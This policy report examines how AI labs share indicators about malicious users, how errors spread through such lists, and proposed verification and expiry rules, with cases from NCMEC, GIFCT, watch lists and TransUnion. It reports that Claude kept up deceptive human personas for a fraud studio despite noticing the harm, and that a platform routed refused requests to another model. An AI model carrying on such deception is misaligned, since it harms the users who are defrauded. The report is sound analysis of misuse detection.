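# Errors in shared threat-indicator lists, and rules for AI labs that share intelligence on malicious users

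## What AI labs share about malicious users

AI labs, the companies that build large AI models and sell access to them, forbid some uses of their systems, including fraud, hacking and weapons work. Their investigators look for such use and close the accounts behind it. Since March 2025, several labs have had a formal agreement to share what they find with one another. Some of this information describes techniques, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, and some points to particular customers through an account name, a payment card or a network address. Banks, internet platforms and security companies have exchanged lists of such customer details for many years, and those lists contain errors. When one organisation makes a mistake, the others copy it, and the person affected may have no way of finding out which organisation made it.

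A case from April 2026 shows why AI labs share intelligence on malicious users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that an app studio in China had used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and run most of the profiles on them. Over two weeks, its investigators counted more than 4,700 invented personas chatting with at least 25,000 real users. The studio had told users that the service was fully human. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, lists the operation as GTG-15001 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", the company's label for an actor it has seen abusing AI). Claude ran about three in four of the profiles shown to users in the United States, who bought in-app coins to keep chatting. The other profiles belonged to gig workers, whom the studio paid to do what Claude could not, such as appear on live video calls.

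The studio had split the work among several AI suppliers. Claude held the conversations, which came to about 2.36 million messages in the two weeks. A small model from another company suggested replies for the gig workers to tap, scored faces for attractiveness and moderated photos and voices. An image-editing model produced the profile pictures, and its supplier presumably saw a customer who edited a lot of portraits. Even Anthropic, which handled by far the most traffic, could not have detected the fraud from the chats. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary role-play or companion service, and no exchange revealed the payments or the pretence of being human. In a few sampled conversations, Claude's reasoning touched on the harm, but Claude stayed in character. Other evidence was outside the chats, such as developer documentation for a screen that appeared only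 while an app store was reviewing the app.

After banning the accounts, Anthropic gave the other AI suppliers the details that concerned their models, and gave Apple and Google the identities under which the studio published its apps. It also published a short list of a few web domains, one network address, a server name, two app package names and ten brand names. Anthropic limited the public list to infrastructure that it judged to be under the operator's control, but it did not publish evidence for each item.

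Sharing also addresses the problem that a user whom one lab turns away can go to another. In May 2026 Anthropic traced a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible to a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in regions where the company does not offer its models. The platform's developers had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and passed its findings to the affected labs and to governments, but the operator was back on Claude within days. Sharing may do no more than give other labs a chance to investigate. Anthropic picked these cases as the most notable of eight months, and it does not report what the recipients did with the details or whether any turned out to be wrong. The cases are good evidence that labs need to share, but they don't show how accurate the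 shared information is.

### The Frontier Model Forum agreement

The labs' formal channel for sharing information is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. On 28 March 2025, in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI piloted the sharing, according to the Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026).

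The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws in models. The Forum's examples include jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its safeguards) and data poisoning (tampering with the data from which a model learns).
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. Here the examples are potential threat actors, attack vectors and cyber-threat indicators.
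- Capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, to carry out cyberattacks or to act autonomously.

Errors are most worrying in the "threats" category, because a potential threat actor is a person or an organisation. If one lab describes a jailbreak wrongly, another lab can type it in and see that it fails, but labs have no comparable test for a report that a certain customer is a criminal.

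The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow. Its announcement refers to key risks to national security and public safety, and a network of fake dating apps would not obviously qualify. Anthropic writes that it shared the GTG-15001 details with the providers "directly", and does not mention the Forum. Labs therefore seem to pass on information about users by at least two routes, and the Forum's documents describe one of them.

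Those documents also limit the purposes for which recipients may use the information. The May brief lists nine permitted uses, from safety research and model evaluations to incident response. The first, threat detection and security, includes "indicators of compromise and threat actor profiling", solely for safety and security purposes. An indicator of compromise is a trace that defenders use to recognise an intrusion. Another permitted use is improving systems that detect anomalous behaviour, unauthorised access or potential misuse. The Forum leaves open whether a lab may suspend a user based on another lab's profile or has to investigate first.

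A year later, the Frontier Model Forum reported in *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (16 February 2026) that members had successfully shared information of all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It gave no figures, such as how many threat actors members had named to each other or how many of those names led to a ban. The Forum also planned to try out sharing with AI companies outside its membership. In the May brief, it repeated that plan and said it was also exploring exchange with governments. The number of organisations that could receive a wrong entry is therefore likely to grow.

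The Frontier Model Forum's overview page, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three documents on information sharing: the announcement, the progress report and the issue brief. Neither the page nor any of the three documents requires a contributing lab to verify what it shares, state its evidence, or notify a user whom it has named to others. They also contain no procedure for appeals or for withdrawing information that proves false or goes out of date.

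The term "false positive" occurs once, in the May brief, in a passage about the reports that companies make to governments after an incident. There the Frontier Model Forum argues that not every anomaly, near-miss or false positive deserves a formal report, and that voluntary sharing suits less serious events better. Taken literally, this means that labs would share some doubtful signals with no instruction to mark them as doubtful. Elsewhere in the brief, the Forum warns that too much sharing could overwhelm participants with "low-value noise", but the burden it describes falls on the labs. The protections it lists are also for the labs, and cover confidentiality, intellectual property and compliance with competition law. It also describes legal ambiguity about what companies may share as an obstacle for the labs.

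This account covers only the public record. The Forum said in its February report that it had "designed and implemented" protocols and policies for sharing, but it has not published them, and its overview page does not include the text of the agreement. These documents may contain rules on verification or withdrawal, but users who lose their accounts and outside researchers have no way to check.

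### Model copying and the planned government centre

The labs' use of the Forum for a more commercial purpose became public on 6 April 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said the three rivals exchanged information to detect "adversarial distillation". Distillation is a standard method of training a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The labs call it adversarial when a competitor does it covertly and against the terms of service.

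Copying of this kind requires many accounts. Anthropic attributes the largest such campaign it reports to Alibaba, and says it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic moved to a second pool. An investigator can read the whole file on one app studio, but can hardly do the same for thousands of accounts. Anthropic writes that it works to attribute suspicious activity to an organisation "instead of banning proxy accounts individually". If the attribution is wrong for some accounts in a pool, a list built from that pool will contain the same error.

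The labs can argue that copying belongs under the agreement, since fraudulent accounts are a form of unauthorised access and since, as Anthropic points out, a copied model does not inherit the safeguards of the original. But the labs also lose business to copies, which gives a contributor a financial reason to treat more users as suspects. None of the Forum's published documents on sharing mentions distillation, including the brief that appeared five weeks after the news.

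The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Such centres already serve industries like water, finance and healthcare, but this would be the first for a technology. The White House's cyber director, the Department of Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation were to set it up. Nick Andersen of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, disclosed that a draft memo was making its way through the agencies, with several options and no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported in February 2026. Andersen wanted to get the centre right so that industry would feel no need to build a parallel one. The government also did not want to duplicate what private companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*.

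The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle in July, a clearinghouse that takes in reports of software flaws and coordinates the repairs. The Treasury manages it, and CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes a new platform where outside parties can report flaws found with AI. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* noted that the proposal mirrors the plan for the AI-ISAC. For this report's purposes, the two differ a good deal, because Gold Eagle lists software flaws, which engineers can reproduce, and keeps no list of malicious users.

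In October President Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure operators and civil society. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) found no sign of CISA in it. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was still missing from public discussion of the force. By early December 2026 the government had not announced the launch of the AI-ISAC. For now, labs share information about malicious users through the Forum and direct contact.

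### How a shared list works

Whatever the channel, a shared list goes through the same six steps.

1. Observe. A lab notices misuse on its own service and picks out indicators. An indicator is a piece of data that the lab takes as a sign of malicious activity, such as an account name, a payment identifier, a network address, a domain or the fingerprint of a file.
2. Enter. The lab puts the indicator on the shared list. Together with whatever the lab records about it, the indicator is now an entry, and the lab is its contributor. A careful contributor records the entry's provenance: who first observed the activity, on what evidence, and through whose hands the entry has passed.
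3. Copy. Other organisations, the recipients, load the entry into their own systems. Among six firms, one entry produces five further copies, and the contributor controls none of them.
4. Match. A recipient finds that something on its own service corresponds to the entry.
5. Act. The recipient decides what follows. It can treat the entry as a lead, which is a reason to investigate, or as proof, in which case it may close the account straight away.
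6. Correct. Somebody discovers that the entry is wrong or out of date. The contributor then makes a withdrawal: it marks the entry as no longer valid and passes that on to everyone who received it.

Software can do most of the copying and matching, but correcting an error depends on a person noticing it. The listed user is best placed to notice but may not know that the list exists. Where users can appeal, the overturn rate, which is the share of decided appeals that succeed, gives some idea of how often the original decision was wrong. Some organisations publish only the share of all filed appeals that succeed, and that figure is used instead. Neither figure covers users who never appealed.

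Information also gets lost as it is shared. At the first step, the contributor has conversations, logs and payment records. By the third, a recipient may have only a line of text and a label. If the recipient closes an account because of that line and reports the closure to the list as its own finding, a third lab sees two labs that agree, although only one of them saw any misuse. The second report lacks an independent origin, which a finding has when the contributor made it from its own evidence without relying on another contributor's entry.

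Errors are either false entries or false matches. An entry is false if the listed person, account or item did not do or contain what is recorded. A false match occurs when a recipient matches a correct entry to the wrong person, account or item. Suppose a lab lists J. Novak as a swindler. If Novak never swindled anyone, the entry is false, and every recipient that acts on it wrongs Novak. If Novak did swindle someone, but another lab closes the account of a different J. Novak, that lab has made a false match.

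A false entry and a false match need different repairs. If the entry is false, the contributor has to withdraw it and every recipient has to delete its copy. If the match is false, withdrawing the entry would let the real swindler back in, so the recipient should restore the innocent user's account and compare more than a name next time. In both cases, the innocent user finds their account closed and usually cannot tell which error caused it.

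### Fingerprints of files and identifiers of people

Some shared lists identify content, such as illegal images, by its hash, a short digital fingerprint that a program computes from a file. An ordinary hash changes completely if anyone alters the file at all, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which still match slightly altered copies. A match can be wrong because a contributor hashed a harmless picture, or because a perceptual hash matched two pictures that merely look alike. But an organisation that finds a match has the file on its own servers. Where the law permits, a reviewer can open the file and compare it with the entry's description without help from the contributor.

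When an identifier of a person, such as a billing identifier, matches one of the recipient's customers, the recipient learns only that the two strings agree. Any evidence of wrongdoing is in the contributor's logs. The recipient can check what the customer has done on its own service, but finding nothing proves little, because a fraudster who uses one lab's model for conversation and another's for pictures, as GTG-15001 did, will look harmless to the second lab.

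Identifiers can also change hands. A correct file hash remains correct because the file's contents are fixed, but a network address may belong to someone else next month, a whole company shares one email domain, and a thief can use a customer's account. An accurate entry can therefore become false without anyone editing it. Some schemes share both hashes and these less stable identifiers, including Lantern, the technology industry's programme for exchanging child-safety signals. AI labs mostly share the less stable kind about malicious users, and recipients cannot check it for themselves.

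### An example: the stolen key

A hypothetical case combines these difficulties. Lab A's investigators see an account using its model to break into computer networks, and they ban it. The account belongs to a small software firm that uses the model in its product. The firm has attacked nobody, but someone has stolen its access key, the secret string its software sends with every request so that the lab can identify and bill the customer. The thief's requests and the firm's appear under the same name in Lab A's records. The case is plausible because Anthropic encountered stolen customer keys in several of its 2026 cases, and it notes that the activity then appears to come from the key's legitimate owner.

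Lab A puts three indicators on the shared list: the firm's email domain, its billing identifier, and the network address of the proxy (a relay server) that the thief connected through. Labs B and C receive the entries.

The first two entries are false because they mark the firm as an intruder. The third is correct, since the thief did use that proxy, but other people use it too. Suppose the firm is also a customer of Lab B, and an unrelated student reaches Lab C through the same proxy. The firm's account at Lab B then matches the two false entries, and the student's account at Lab C falsely matches the correct one. Neither lab has seen Lab A's logs, and Lab A does not yet know about the theft. If it finds out, Lab B and Lab C will each have two false entries to remove, though the proxy's address may still be worth keeping on the list.

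## Checking an entry before it is shared

In the stolen-key example, Lab A did not require anyone to check whether the customer and the attacker were the same person before the warning went out. Operators of older shared lists differ widely in the checks they require before sharing an entry. Some have three people look at it before anyone else can use it, while others let a single contributor add it and rely on somebody to object if it is wrong.

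### Three reviews for each file

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual abuse online. Technology companies can scan their services using its list of hashes of abuse images and videos. A company that finds a match can remove the file and report it to NCMEC, which makes the report available to the police. A false entry could therefore bring an innocent person to the attention of the police. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), a file goes on the list only after a triple review.

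In 2023 NCMEC invited Concentrix, an outside company that moderates content for large firms, to check the whole list (Concentrix, 2024). Nine moderators gave each of the 538,922 files (325,885 videos and 213,037 images) two separate reviews against the definition in federal law. The work ran from 16 October to 8 December 2023, and the moderators agreed with NCMEC on 99.99% of the files.

That left 59 exceptions, about one file in 9,100. The moderators judged that 50 of them did not meet the definition. Five more were cartoons or anime that also fell outside it, two were damaged videos that would not play, and in two files the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC took all 59 off the list in less than five business days, including the four that nobody had shown to be wrong. Removing an entry seems right if nobody can check it any more.

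Concentrix donated the audit, which NCMEC values at $300,000, or about 56 cents a file. The cost per file was low because the reviews were quick. Concentrix reports that the nine moderators spent 40% to 65% of their time reviewing. If all nine worked eight-hour days on every weekday of the period, each review took roughly four to six seconds. Most of these files must have been easy to judge, but no lab could check an account's history that quickly.

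The moderators also knew that every file they reviewed was already on the list, and their task was to agree or disagree with NCMEC. People in that position may agree too readily.

### What happens when reviewers see earlier votes

An experiment with the Dutch National Police suggests how large this effect could be. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, had two police specialists classify 2,031 images and videos that a colleague had already classified. The choices were child sexual abuse material, animal pornography and "other". The specialists worked blind on about half of the files and could look up the earlier votes for the rest. They agreed with each other on 89.4% of the files they classified blind and on 97.1% of those where they could see the votes.

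The blind figure is less impressive than it looks because about four in five of those files were abuse material. Two people labelling at random in the same proportions would have agreed on about 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.67 for the files the specialists checked blind and 0.89 for the others.

The two halves of the experiment used different files, which may explain part of the gap. But Rottier and colleagues warn that some reviewers probably followed earlier votes, which would hide real doubt. Some doubt remained even with the votes visible. *Beyond Accuracy* (Rottier, 2025), the thesis behind the paper, reports that all three votes matched on 1,257 of 1,373 records. On another 76, the two specialists agreed with each other but not with their colleague's original vote.

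In a discussion afterwards, the specialists explained why they had disagreed. Age was hard to estimate. Some pictures looked harmless unless a reviewer recognised them as part of a known series of abuse images, and only one of the two might have seen the series before. Workload also mattered. One specialist said they had gone through 120,000 images the previous day and had probably missed something.

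Trained people disagree about abuse images. NCMEC's 99.99% figure does not contradict that, because its list contains only files that had already passed a triple review, and reviewers are more likely to have excluded the harder cases. An operator keeps a list accurate partly by leaving out doubtful items, which also leaves out some real abuse material.

Operators differ in how many reviews they require for each file. One organisation that Rottier and colleagues interviewed cut its reviews from three to two after an internal evaluation found that the third added little. Another varies the number and insists on several reviews for pictures of older teenagers. Rottier and colleagues recommend two reviewers for takedown lists, plus another when a reviewer flags a file as uncertain. For material that may be used in a criminal case, they recommend three reviewers who cannot see each other's votes.

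### A terrorism database with little feedback

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit, leaves most of the checking to its member companies. A member that finds terrorist content on its service computes a hash of it, attaches labels and adds the result to a shared database. Other members compare their users' uploads with the database and decide for themselves what to do about a match. Anthropic joined in 2025, but GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* does not list it among the companies that use the database or are connecting to it.

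Members use a taxonomy, a written set of criteria, to agree on what belongs in the database. Under GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022), a hash qualifies if its content is associated with a group on the UN Security Council's sanctions list, comes from the perpetrator of an attack for which GIFCT has activated its incident procedure, or fits one of several behavioural criteria. The behavioural criteria describe the type of content rather than the group behind it.

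At first, GIFCT used only the UN list to decide what qualified for its database. The list gave members an outside authority to rely on, but GIFCT (2021) explained that the manifestos of far-right attackers did not qualify, because nearly everything in the database related to al-Qaeda, the Taliban, the Islamic State and other UN-designated groups. GIFCT has since widened the criteria, and members now have to use much more judgment.

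At the end of 2025 the database held about 2.4 million hashes for about 408,000 distinct items, or roughly six per item. People who repost a video often alter it to escape detection, and each new version can need another hash. Almost 120,000 hashes carry the label of a single attack, the filmed killing of one person in Udaipur, India, in 2022. A contributor who misjudges a widely copied video may leave thousands of hashes to withdraw.

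Members can record whether they agree with an entry's labels and whether it meets the criteria. At the end of 2025, about 2% of hashes (around 48,000) had any such feedback, roughly the same share as a year earlier. The vast majority of the feedback agreed with the entry, but members choose which hashes to comment on, so this is weak evidence about the other 98%. Members may have checked a hash without feedback and been satisfied with it, or nobody may have checked it. GIFCT also notes that all participating members can see the comments, so later comments may follow earlier ones.

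GIFCT (2022) carried out a first sampling and review of hashes, but its 2025 account of the database gives no error rate. The entries may well be accurate, but outsiders have no figure to compare with NCMEC's.

Removal also depends largely on the contributor. A member may remove its own hashes after a periodic review, after another member objects, or because extremists have begun to use the content differently. Privacy law obliges companies to delete content after a time, and the contributor can then no longer check its own entry. According to GIFCT, members "may choose" to remove hashes when they no longer have the original file, so some entries could well remain after the evidence for them has been deleted.

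### Narrow and contested categories

The two lists differ partly because their reviewers have to decide different things. NCMEC's reviewers apply one definition from one country's law and can usually decide from the file alone. The GIFCT taxonomy has to serve companies with different definitions of terrorism. Of the behavioural labels in the database, 75.62% are for glorification of terrorist acts, 16.02% for graphic violence, 6.29% for recruitment and instruction, and 2.07% for imminent credible threats.

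Glorification is hard to judge because it depends on what somebody meant. A practitioner whom Rottier interviewed said that some admirers of Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, post birthday greetings to him. The practitioner was unsure whether this glorifies the crime, and expected colleagues to differ. The same greeting could also appear in a news report about Breivik's admirers, and a hash of an image of the greeting does not show which way it was used.

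Another practitioner in the same study held the opposite view, that terrorist content is easier to flag because abuse images involve more nuances. The Dutch experiment gives this some support, since a teenager's age is also hard to estimate. But age is a matter of fact, while reviewers who disagree about whether something glorifies terrorism may already agree on the facts. Adding a third reviewer would then only add another opinion.

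Labs face this problem with almost every label they might put on a user. "Cybercriminal", "extremist" and "foreign influence operator" each require a judgment about the person, and labs in different countries will judge differently. Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight* (2025), which summarises a discussion among the initiative's members, warns that definitions of terrorism are inconsistent and that the potential for misidentification grows as companies move from hashes to usernames and other identifiers. An entry should therefore describe an act, in words specific enough for a second person to check whether they are true. For example, a reviewer can test "used the model to run commands on a network without its owner's permission" against logs.

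### Terrorist watch-list nominations, 2007 to 2014

The US government's consolidated terrorist watch list is more like what the labs are building than a hash database is, because its entries are about people. Agencies nominate people based on files that most users of the list never see. The Justice Department's inspector general published several audits of this process between 2007 and 2009. Their figures do not describe the list today, but few other audits are as detailed.

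For the *Follow-Up Audit of the Terrorist Screening Center* (2007), the inspector general tested 105 records that had already been through the centre's routine quality checks and found that 38% contained errors or inconsistencies the checks had missed. A record can contain a wrong detail about the right person, so this figure is not the share of people who were innocent. But a wrong detail can also lead to a false match. An audit in March 2008 found that some FBI field offices had sent nominations straight to the National Counterterrorism Center, bypassing the review at FBI headquarters.

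The 2009 audit, *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Terrorist Watchlist Nomination Practices*, also covered omissions. The auditors reviewed 216 terrorism investigations and found that in 15% of them, the FBI had failed to nominate subjects it should have nominated under its own policy. They also examined 68,669 identities on the list and traced about 35% to cases with outdated terrorism classifications or classifications unrelated to terrorism. In another audit in 2014, the inspector general reported improvements and remaining weaknesses.

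The FBI had written rules and a review stage throughout, but the connection between a record and the case behind it seems to have failed. A reviewer who sees only the record can check whether the fields are complete and consistent, but has to open the case file to learn whether the suspicion still stands. If the labs set up a central office that checks the format of entries, it will have the same limitation. Someone with access to the logs must check the suspicion itself, and for now that means the contributor.

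### The evidence behind a ban

Research that Anthropic published in June 2026 gives a very rough indication of how good the labs' own evidence is. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. To sort the users' actions into the categories of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, they summarized each account's activity and extracted the techniques from the summary. This gave 13,873 observations, nearly 17 per account.

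These accounts were only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned in the period. The researchers chose the ones with enough detail to map the techniques, and Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) likewise describes them as the cases with enough detail for a thorough assessment. Anthropic therefore banned other accounts for cyber misuse on less detailed records, but it does not say how many.

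A lab should use separate tests for banning a user and for sharing an entry about them, and a ban should never create an entry automatically. A lab can justify a ban with little evidence. If a user asks for ransomware to use on a hospital and sends nothing else, the lab can reasonably close the account, even though a researcher could not fill in a table of techniques from that one request. The lab also has to act on risk, and it can restore the account if the user explains. But other labs will treat a shared entry as a finding about a customer, and they have no logs to check it against.

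The same research shows why a risk score cannot replace evidence. Guru and colleagues gave each account a score from 0 to 100 by adding ratings for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm, and the actual or potential impact. They didn't multiply the ratings because a single zero would have made the whole score zero, and they wanted to keep partial warnings visible. In their example, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. The user meant no harm, but the score still reflects a risk because the exploit would work.

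That is a sensible way to decide which cases an investigator should open first. But a recipient who saw only the score could not tell the careless beginner from a criminal. Counting each user's techniques would not help either. The spy operation that the researchers gave the maximum score of 100 used 30 techniques, and several low-risk users used more.

### What a contributor should have to show

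A classifier, meaning software that scores activity for signs of misuse, can also flag mostly innocent accounts when misuse is rare. In an invented example, a lab has a million accounts, 100 of which belong to attackers. Its classifier catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. That is about 1,000 innocent accounts, so only 9% of the roughly 1,100 flagged accounts belong to attackers. Any very rare offence leads to a similar result, so a lab should use a classifier score alone only to support an investigation, never to justify an entry in a shared list.

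Rottier and colleagues studied organisations that run hash databases and found that none trusts automated systems to decide by themselves that content is illegal. In its assessment of the child-safety programme Lantern, the consultancy BSR recommended a robust process for checking the quality of shared signals.

Two people should approve an entry, and the second should not know what the first concluded. If each reviewer wrongly approves one false entry in ten, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one false entry in a hundred, compared with one in ten if the second simply follows the first. At a lab, the second reviewer only needs to read the evidence, without seeing the first investigator's verdict, and write down what it shows. If the two disagree, a third person can decide, or the lab can choose not to share the finding.

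Even independent reviewers will make the same mistake if they read the same incomplete file. In the stolen-key case, both would have blamed the software firm because every malicious request carried its name. Reviewers should therefore have to answer a few fixed questions about innocent explanations, such as whether someone else could have been using the account and whether the activity could be authorised security work. Anthropic runs a verification programme for people who defend networks, since attackers and defenders make many of the same requests. In the stolen-key case, checking where the requests came from or calling the customer might have been enough to clear the firm.

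The labs also need to write down how sure a contributor must be before listing someone. The US watch list uses "reasonable suspicion", which requires facts an official can state, not just a hunch. That is a low bar for an entry that several companies may act on. The labs could set a higher one by comparing the harm from each kind of error. If they think listing one innocent customer is as bad as failing to warn about nine attackers, they should list somebody only when they are more than 90% sure. At exactly 90%, an average of one entry in ten would be false, and the harm from it would equal the benefit of the nine correct warnings.

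People will argue about the ratio, and investigators cannot measure their certainty to the percentage point. A stated threshold is still useful because an entry contains two claims, that the misuse happened and that the identifier belongs to whoever was responsible. An investigator who is 95% sure of the misuse and, given that, 90% sure that the account holder did it is only about 86% sure of both. The entry would fail a 90% test even though each claim passes on its own. Lab A was nearly certain about the break-ins but had hardly considered the firm's role.

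Finally, the contributor must keep enough evidence for someone else to repeat the check. For an account, that would include the relevant requests and responses, their times and network addresses, the rule that the user broke, and the innocent explanations that the reviewers considered and why they rejected them. The contributor can keep this evidence private. If it has to delete the evidence, it should withdraw the entry at the same time. GIFCT lets its members choose whether to do this, which is less risky for hashes than for identifiers that can pass to a new user.

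Large pools of accounts, such as those behind model copying, need a different procedure. Reviewers can examine the rule that linked the accounts, such as a shared payment card, and then check a random sample of them by hand. If the sample includes customers unconnected to the operation, the lab should tighten the rule before sharing anything.

### When there is no time to check

Checking an entry takes time, which is a problem when an attack may be under way. An investigator who sees a user moving through a hospital's network cannot wait until Monday for a colleague to read the file. Waiting would also harm people who are as innocent as a customer whom a lab lists by mistake.

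The hash databases handle unfinished checks in two ways. One organisation in the Dutch study keeps an item in a provisional state until three reviewers have given the same answer, then adds it to the database. This is safe, but it doesn't help the hospital. GIFCT has an urgent procedure for footage that attackers film themselves. Its board, rather than the contributor, formally decides whether the emergency is real, and members can then add hashes of the footage. GIFCT activated its wider incident framework 14 times in 2025 but opened the database to attackers' footage in only two of those cases, both live-streamed stabbings.

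Labs could combine the two in a provisional entry, which they share at once but which has a short life:

1. One investigator may post the entry if serious harm is likely before a second person can review it. The investigator writes down the facts and the harm expected.
2. The entry carries a provisional mark and an expiry time 72 hours later, and recipients' software must read both.
3. Recipients treat it as a lead. They may look at the matching account straight away, but they need evidence of their own to close it.
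4. A second reviewer goes through the evidence within the 72 hours, even if the danger has passed.
5. If the reviewer confirms the entry, it becomes an ordinary one. If not, it expires without anyone having to act, and the contributor tells recipients whether the evidence contradicted it or the review was simply late.

The 72-hour limit on provisional entries is a judgment call. It gives a lab time to find a reviewer over a weekend, and it is short enough to limit the damage from false entries. Suppose the labs post 100 provisional entries a month and one in five is false. If entries expire after three days, about ten are active at any time, two of them false. If they never expired, the list would hold 1,200 after a year, 240 of them false. Faster checking would also help, but most of the protection comes from the expiry.

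In the stolen-key case, Lab A could have warned Labs B and C within minutes. Lab B would have looked at the firm's account, found ordinary use and left it open. Lab A's second reviewer, who must check whether someone else was using the account, would have had three days to notice that the break-in requests came through a proxy the firm had never used. The two false entries would then have dropped off the list.

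If reviewers are overworked, this procedure will let correct entries expire, giving attackers some relief. This mainly hurts the labs, which can hire more reviewers, whereas an innocent customer can do nothing about a false entry that stays on the list. Contributors may also be tempted to call everything urgent, because a provisional entry needs only one signature. To discourage this, the labs should count how many provisional entries each contributor posts and how many survive review. A contributor whose provisional entries mostly fail review should lose the right to post them.

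## Choosing identifiers that point to the right user

Even when every detail of an entry is correct and two careful reviewers have approved it, an innocent person can lose their account if they have the same identifier as the malicious user. How often that happens depends on the kind of identifier, and the older lists provide numbers for several kinds.

### Names

In February 2011 Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California. The dealer ran a credit check through TransUnion, one of the three big US credit bureaus. The report carried an alert that his name matched one on the Treasury Department's sanctions list, which covers terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans generally may not do business. The salesman refused to sell Ramirez the car, so his wife had to buy it in her name.

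According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Transunion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), TransUnion compared only first and last names. The same credit report contained enough to clear Ramirez, because it gave the birth dates of the two listed men with similar names, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020). One was born in 1951 and the other in the 1960s, while Ramirez was born in 1976.

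TransUnion matched people more carefully for tax liens and bankruptcies, where it required at least one identifier besides the name, such as an address or a date of birth. It didn't apply its usual accuracy procedures to the sanctions alerts because it believed the credit-reporting law didn't cover them, since an outside vendor held the data. Another appeals court rejected that view in 2010. The same year, Treasury officials warned the company that a product without "rudimentary checks" could harm innocent consumers.

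The vendor's software had also accepted similar spellings, so Cortez matched Cortes. TransUnion began requiring exact name matches, and its false-positive rate fell from about 5% to about 0.5%. But it could not show that any alert it had sold was correct. Sanctioned people who apply for a US car loan under their own names must be very rare, so almost everyone who matches will simply share a name with someone on the list. If the 0.5% refers to all the people checked, a million credit checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts.

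Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people. The group included only people who had asked TransUnion for their files between January and July 2011 and received a letter about a possible match, so the number of people flagged was probably higher. During those seven months, TransUnion sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. A jury awarded the group more than $60 million, which the Ninth Circuit cut to about $40 million.

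The U.S. Supreme Court then ruled that only those 1,853 people could sue in federal court over the careless matching. It found that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm because their alerts had stayed in TransUnion's own files. Only Ramirez could sue on the two other claims, which were about the letters. The vote was five to four, and Howe reports in *Court limits standing in credit-reporting lawsuit* that the dissenters thought Congress had given all 8,185 a right to sue. The ruling limited who could sue but did not endorse matching people by name.

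AI labs have even less reason to rely on names, since a user can often open an account under an invented one. A name can support a match based on other evidence, and a different date of birth is a good reason to doubt a match.

### Network addresses

Every request to an AI model arrives from an IP address, the number used to route the reply back. IPv4, the older and still common kind, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses. Internet providers have run short of them, so many now put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single address.

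Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common it is for many subscribers to share one address, using the logs of a company that delivers web pages for other sites. One household's traffic varies erratically from hour to hour, but the combined traffic of many households rises and falls smoothly with the time of day. The researchers looked for single addresses with that smooth daily curve. They added up the traffic of real households until the curve appeared, and estimated that it takes at least 50 to 100 subscribers to produce it.

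In July 2025 such addresses made up 1.6% of the active IPv4 addresses and sent 41.1% of the IPv4 traffic. The 1.6% is less reliable, because on networks that should give each household its own address, the method labelled up to about 2% of addresses as massively shared, and some of those labels may be mistakes. A mislabelled household sends little traffic, so these mistakes should have less effect on the 41.1%. The share has been rising since early 2024.

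The problem is much worse in countries that came late to the internet and received few addresses. In Somalia, 97% of the traffic came from massively shared addresses, compared with 20% to 40% in the United States and the larger European countries. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed found signs that users behind shared addresses are already penalized for sharing them. Both work at Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks. Cloudflare's customers limited traffic from addresses shared by a provider's subscribers three times as often as traffic from other addresses, even though bots made, on average, only 7% of the requests from the shared addresses and 13.1% of those from the others. If AI labs list addresses, many of the people they wrongly suspect will be in Africa and Asia.

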